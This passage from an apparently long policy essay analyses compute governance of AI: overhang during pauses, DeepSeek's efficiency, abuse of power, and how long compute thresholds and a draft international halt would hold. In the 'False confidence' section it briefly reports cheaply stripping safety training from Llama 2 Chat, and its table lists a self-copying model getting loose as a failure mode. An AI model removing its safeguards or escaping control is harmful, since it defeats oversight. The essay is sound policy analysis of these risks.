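More compute also leaves less time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind, with compute doubling every six months. If the follower resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits until month 24, it needs only 5.74 months. In Gan's example, both countries gain enough from the deal to pay for the necessary monitoring only while catching up would take more than 6.89 months, which is the case until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out a deal from the start. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the dates.

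A growing stock of chips can also leave more compute for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a developer that normally spends half of its compute on making models more capable. If a pause delays its start by a year and its compute quadruples in that time, it can follow its original schedule with one eighth of the larger total and use some of the rest to make the models safer. But a regulator would have to hold the developer to that schedule after the pause, when the temptation to race would be strongest.

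A slow, planned exit would reduce the danger. AI Impacts suggests raising the ceiling gradually or replacing it with safety tests. A fixed cap also gives other developers time to catch up, and *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* warns that a moratorium could leave many of them just below the threshold, ready to race when it lifts. *The Closing Window* argues that a pause lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research as well. These would slow the build-up of better algorithms, but governments would have to monitor researchers as well as hardware.

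Some people who take overhang seriously still prefer a crude compute cap to none. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's co-authors guesses that the chance of a great future is 20% without a slowdown, 50% with ten years of harsh compute caps, and 95% if governments carry out Plan A well. The post also cites another co-author's guess that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom often favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he also warns that a badly run pause could do net harm.

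The harm from overhang would outweigh the benefit of a cap if chip stocks kept growing and algorithms kept improving at nearly their old rates, safety research gained little from the delay, and the cap then collapsed. Governments could check for most of these conditions during the cap by tracking chip purchases, repeating standard training experiments and seeing whether known safety problems were being solved. After the cap ended, the clearest sign of harm would be new capabilities arriving faster than testers and defenders could handle, and faster than they would have arrived without the cap.

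### Induced efficiency and the DeepSeek case

Developers who can't get enough chips have reason to look for methods that need fewer. If those methods spread, a restriction could lower the compute needed for dangerous capabilities everywhere. The usual example is DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month.

DeepSeek's technical report says that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The company used 2,048 chips, so the work would have taken about 57 days. The chip-hour figure is plausible, because completing V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time would require each chip to run at about a third of its top speed, which is normal for a large training run.

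The price covers only the official training of V3. DeepSeek states in its report that this excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, and buying the chips instead of renting them would have cost far more at the start. In September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, using 512 H800s. That figure excludes the cost of training V3.

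The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under the export rules of October 2022. It calculated just as fast but exchanged data with neighbouring chips less than half as quickly. Several of DeepSeek's techniques reduced the effect of this limit or saved computation and memory:

- The mixture-of-experts design used only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters for each token.
- The software sent each token to experts on no more than four servers, which reduced traffic between servers.
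- A schedule called DualPipe let chips calculate and exchange data at the same time, so they spent less time waiting.
- DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and run faster.
- A method called multi-head latent attention compressed the model's record of the text it had already read, which saved memory during inference.

Slow connections gave DeepSeek a particular reason to develop the methods for reducing and hiding traffic. The other methods would save money for any developer. Barnett's catalogue of innovations in leading open models lists 17 for V3, of which DeepSeek had developed only five. Even that share may be too high, since companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek's engineers still had to make the listed ideas work together.

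Some people concluded from DeepSeek's R1 model that export controls could not contain AI capabilities, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Others replied that DeepSeek had probably needed many chips to develop its methods by trial and error, and would need more to serve its users. DeepSeek's leaders have said that a lack of compute holds the company back compared with its American competitors.

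V3's efficiency also fits the existing trend. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, six times as much as V3 took 21 months later. The compute required therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, close to the slowest common estimate of algorithmic progress. The true rate was higher because V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, but the difference can be explained without a sudden break from the trend. V3 looks more surprising next to Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and took more than 11 times as much compute. But much of that gap comes from Meta's choice of a design that uses every parameter for every token.

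DeepSeek's V3 is weak evidence that export controls are useless, because the company trained it on chips that Nvidia had designed to be legal for sale to China and that BIS banned only in October 2023. The model shows what a skilled company could do with slightly weakened chips, but it is little evidence of what the company could do without them. It does show that a company can have far less compute than the richest developers without falling far behind them.

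It is harder to tell whether scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient than it would otherwise have been. Sastry and colleagues point out that developers already have strong incentives to improve their algorithms, since a more efficient method lets them do more with any amount of compute. Barnett adds that strict caps could push researchers towards methods that work especially well with little compute. Those methods would damage compute governance the most, because small groups could use them too.

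A simple calculation shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose a restriction cuts a developer's compute to a quarter of what it would have been, but raises its algorithmic progress from 3× to 4× a year. The developer makes up the loss in

log 4 / log(4/3) ≈ 4.8 years

and is better off after that. If scarcity raises progress only to 3.2× a year, making up the loss takes more than 21 years. To find out which is closer, researchers could compare the efficiency of restricted and unrestricted developers before and after the controls began, allowing for differences in money, talent and distillation. The harm would exceed the benefit if the restriction made efficiency grow so much faster that dangerous capabilities became affordable to many groups sooner than they would have without it.

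### Concentration of power

A government that controls compute has a say in who can build advanced AI, and it can abuse that power. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could infringe on civil liberties, protect powerful companies and entrench authoritarian governments. Companies might persuade regulators to write rules that keep out competitors. Requiring several parties to approve a training run would make it harder for any one of them to act recklessly, but it would also let each of them block useful research.

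The paper proposes five guardrails:

- Leave consumer hardware, small-scale AI work and chips not meant for AI outside the rules.
- Collect as little information as possible and protect it well.
- Use compute controls only for harms so severe that punishing someone afterwards would not be enough.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Set legal limits on regulators' powers, with public consultation, court review, protection for whistleblowers and published reports.

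Sastry and colleagues cite two earlier critics, Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, who warned in 2023 about the dangers of central control over computing. Thierer also stressed the economic cost of making people ask permission to use it. Neither was responding to these guardrails, but their objections apply because the guardrails depend on the same governments that would hold the power, and a legislature could repeal them.

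A commenter on the forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that fears of a global dictatorship are exaggerated, because governments have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating one. This is a fair answer to the most extreme fear, but controls on compute would affect many more people than controls on uranium, because far more companies and researchers use computing.

Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse because smaller machines become capable of dangerous things, and a government has to control those machines too. Eventually it can no longer follow the first guardrail, which is to leave small-scale computing alone. BlueDot Impact expects any such regime to become stricter, with growing risks to privacy and a greater concentration of power, and says it may be impossible to maintain forever. Controls meant only to oversee the largest developers have less of this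 problem, because the largest training runs keep growing.

Openness could spread some of the power. Plan A's co-author proposes publishing all training code and algorithms so that new companies could enter the market and outside experts could check regulators' decisions. But secret projects could use the published algorithms too. He estimates that full openness would let them use about 38% of total progress, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy.

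Concentration of power would outweigh the safety benefit if governments repeatedly used compute controls against critics, competitors or harmless research, and neither courts nor legislatures could stop them. Early warning signs would include regulators refusing access without giving reasons and granting exemptions to well-connected companies. If the largest companies' share of compute grew, that would be weaker evidence, because it might have grown without any regulation.

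### False confidence

A government that controls large training runs may believe it has dealt with AI risk even though some dangers need very little compute. According to *The Closing Window*, a training threshold works only if models below it remain harmless. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used $200 and a single graphics processor to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model. The altered model then answered most harmful requests. Regulators relying on rules aimed at large data centres would not have detected the experiment.

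Regulation can also weaken voluntary caution. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI development, warns about rules with so many loopholes that they depend on developers' honesty. The people most concerned about risk might then leave AI development while less careful people race ahead. The essay adds that badly aimed rules, such as restrictions on deploying language models but not on training them, could have the same result.

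The best reply is that compute governance can be combined with other measures. Sastry and colleagues say that small, specialised models need different policies, and they want society to use its largest computers to develop defences against these models. Executive Order 14110, for example, combined its compute thresholds with a call to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening takes place when someone tries to turn a design into a physical organism, so it helps regardless of which model produced the design. Similarly, repairing software flaws faster helps protect against hackers regardless of which model they use.

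Even so, officials' time and political attention are limited, and a single number in a law is easier to agree on than a programme of biosecurity or software repair. Governments could check whether they are neglecting other defences by comparing the money and staff each approach gets, and by recording the training compute of models involved in serious incidents. If most of the harm came from models below the threshold while work on other defences shrank because officials relied on the threshold, compute governance would be making people less safe. Incident counts alone would not prove this, since there might be few incidents above the threshold because the rules were working.

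## How long would a limit on compute hold, and for which aims?

A limit on compute could prevent dangerous models from being built on unregistered hardware for between a few months and about 15 years. The duration depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve, but also on how small a cluster regulators can detect. The duration is decisive for an international halt but hardly matters for a law that only requires the largest developers to report on their work.

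### A simple model of the time left

Suppose a dangerous model takes N FLOP to train today, the largest training run that could escape notice is U FLOP, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. The limit holds until the falling requirement meets the largest unseen run:

years left = ln(N / U) / ln(g)

The inputs here are illustrative. Nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would take, so let N be 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. For U, assume that governments register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They calculate that 16 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. In about five months, the same chips would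 perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1/500 of N.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the largest unseen run is thirty times bigger, for example because a site with 480 H100s is not on the register.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years left if U = 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Years left if U = 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 15 | 6.9 |
| 3× | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| 6× | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 16× | 2.2 | 1.0 |
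| 60× | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The rates from 3× to 60× cover the usual estimates of algorithmic progress, and 1.5× is close to the rate Patel and Han measured in small training runs.

On these inputs, a government that relied on satellites alone would have no time. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about ten megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the same speed, that many chips could perform more than 10^26 FLOP in five months.

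### Which input matters most

The rate of algorithmic progress has the largest effect. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by 1.7× a year instead of 3×, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time left would double from 5.7 to about 11 years. To gain as much time by finding smaller clusters, regulators would have to reduce the largest unseen run to 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s can finish in seven hours. Halving the largest unseen run adds less than eight months if the compute needed falls by 3× a year, and two months if it falls by 60×.

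The compute a dangerous model needs is also very uncertain, but this matters less than the uncertainty about the rate. At 3× a year, the limit lasts 3.6 years if the model needs 10^25 FLOP and almost ten years if it needs 10^28. A thousandfold difference in the compute needed therefore changes how long the limit lasts by less than threefold, while the range of rates in the table changes it tenfold.

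Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 352 for models of the size typical in 2023. A jump that large would close almost all of the 500-fold gap at once.

The formula applies one rate of algorithmic progress to everybody. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, people who have only small clusters will benefit less, and the limit will last longer than calculated. But the formula covers only training from scratch, and someone who downloads or steals a dangerous model doesn't need to train one. The formula gives the time until somebody could train such a model unnoticed, which may be well before anybody does.

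### The agreement that depends most on compute

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted an agreement to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto its decisions. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
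| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only approved techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors would track new chips from factory to data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners could keep running existing models under supervision.

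The draft needs nearly every assumption of compute governance to hold at once, perhaps for decades. It uses a limit on compute as a second-best substitute for a limit on what models can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The ban is set below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-R1 to leave a margin for better algorithms. That margin would shrink as algorithms improved, so the coalition would have to keep lowering the ceiling. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could produce one after 4.2 years if algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, or after 1.1 years at 60×.

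The limit on unregistered clusters would have to keep falling too. At 3× a year, it would drop from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway.

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because limits on hardware would not be enough. Many of the innovations that Barnett catalogued required no more than eight H100s, and the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. The coalition would ban work that makes general-purpose models more capable or helps developers evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for officials to interview.

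If these restrictions slowed progress from 3× to 1.5× a year, the limit would last 15 years instead of 5.7. Better searches for hidden chips could not realistically add that much time. But research is the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a small team using a legal server leaves few traces. Scher and colleagues cite restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. These are only partly comparable, because universities around the world already teach machine learning and publish research on it.

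Governments are also unlikely to find every cluster above 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* likewise concludes that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the permitted size shrinks. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites remain more effective, because inspectors can follow each chip however few a violation requires. If governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. The chips they miss will also age, and Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips usually last only a few years.

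Two other treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would license hardware only above 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. These rules would be easier to enforce, but in the model they would last only 4.0 and 1.9 years at 3× a year.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that new methods could weaken it, particularly those that depend less on large training runs. In the model, each year of delay shortens the time left by a year.

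### How one failure leads to another

The assumptions are not independent. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Reversibility | Failures |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; states fail to deter violations |
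| Difficult | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new ones; developers learn to train across small, scattered sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics changes, for example through war or the rise of new powers |
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or heavier inference make training thresholds obsolete; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; a model that can survive and copy itself without human help gets loose |

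The paper then judges which failures could cause or worsen others. Nine of the other 14 could lead to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model or add to the harm from it. They include untracked chips, better algorithms and scattered training. Eight could cause states to refuse verification or worsen the effects of a refusal. For instance, if hidden chips are common, inspections have to be more intrusive, and governments are less likely to accept them.

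Failures that are easy to reverse can lead to ones that are not. If a government refuses inspections in the first year of an agreement, the refusal may do permanent damage even if the government changes its mind a year later. It may cause limits on research to collapse, letting researchers publish better algorithms, which can't be made secret again. Better algorithms make a dangerous model easier to train, and once a developer has trained one, nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

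Some failures also reinforce each other. If a state defeats the monitoring of its chips, its rivals may stop trusting the inspections and withdraw from them. With fewer inspections, cheating on the monitoring does more harm because nothing else is likely to reveal it.

These links are one author's judgements, and counting them doesn't show how strong they are. Untracked chips in a country with few engineers would matter less than the same number in China. The ratings also apply to a strict regime that needs high confidence. *The Closing Window* notes that comprehensive monitoring is less relevant to governments that would be satisfied with company reports or legal liability.

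The paper also finds no clear "point of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise in advance a model that could automate AI research. The paper therefore recommends acting early. This argument is strongest for measures that sacrifice little and keep options open, such as recording where new chips go. It is weaker for a halt, which gives up the benefits of better models from the start.

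### Four aims compared

How much a failed assumption costs depends on what the government is trying to achieve:

| Aim | What has to be true | What one failure costs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency from leading developers | New dangers appear first in the largest developers' models; compute or spending identifies those developers | Some capable models go unreported until legislators update the rule |
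| Keeping a lead over a rival state | Chips and rented compute can be withheld; few firms can make them; extra compute still buys better models; the rival's response doesn't cancel the gain | The lead shrinks, usually by degrees |
| Denying a dangerous capability to small groups | The capability stays expensive to train; large runs are visible; nobody publishes, leaks or distils a capable model | A single released model can end the protection for good |
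| A verified international halt | Nearly all nine assumptions; research slows down; rival states accept inspections | One hidden training run may defeat the agreement, and suspicion of one may break it up |

A compute threshold holds up best when its aim is transparency, because it still covers most frontier companies even if it misses an efficient model such as Kimi K2.5. But transparency does not by itself stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

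If the aim is to keep a lead, the model of the time left is mostly irrelevant, because better algorithms that both countries share don't change the gap between them. If chips equal to a tenth of the leader's supply leak, the leader still has a tenfold advantage. But the lead may be short when measured in time. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

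Keeping a dangerous model from small groups is much harder. In the illustrative model, an unregistered cluster can train the dangerous model after 5.7 years at 3× a year. But open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so small groups might be able to download a dangerous model years before they could train one. A limit on compute can therefore protect against small groups only if it stops every developer who might release such a model, or if other rules prevent the release.

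A halt has to meet the same standard, and every major state has to trust that the others are meeting it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would last until the next most advanced country caught up, probably in a couple of years. A halt is the only one of the four aims that would prevent leading developers themselves from building a catastrophically dangerous model, which is why its supporters accept these demanding conditions.

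Some measures help with several aims. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead. The chips would then stay in large data centres, where regulators can count them. Other measures help one aim at the expense of another. Export controls may preserve an American lead, but if they prompt China to build a separate chip industry, a halt would be harder to verify.

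### Political will

A halt also depends on the assumption that governments will want a limit enough to accept its drawbacks and inspect one another. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and measures to build trust, then adding restrictions as support grows.

Support for slowing down grew in 2026. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. A statement asking for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe had already attracted tens of thousands of signatures in late 2025.

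So far, these calls have produced mild commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It could improve transparency, but its reported terms include no limit on training or chips.

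The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, a first step towards the trust that a halt would need. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Two months later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

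Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said in a speech that he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could help governments agree on which capabilities are dangerous. But Bessent warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, and the reported agreements don't let either country count or inspect the other's chips.

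At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump also called for caution and said the technology had some negative aspects. Xi did not offer to open Chinese data centres to inspectors, so his call for coordination committed him to little.

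Chip controls cause friction between the United States and China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes fresh tension over American restrictions on advanced chips, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent saying that the United States will restrict sales of these chips to China. A government that uses compute to hold back a rival will have trouble persuading that rival that a shared limit is fair. It might offer access to chips in return for inspections. The draft by Scher and colleagues does something similar by letting only coalition members buy AI chips.

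*The Closing Window* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites even though they deeply mistrusted each other. But those governments already had nuclear weapons, and nobody disputed the danger, whereas experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be. A serious accident could change political opinion within weeks, but chips with reliable monitoring features would take years to design and install. If political support for limits comes late, governments may have to choose between rules they cannot verify and switching off much of their hardware.
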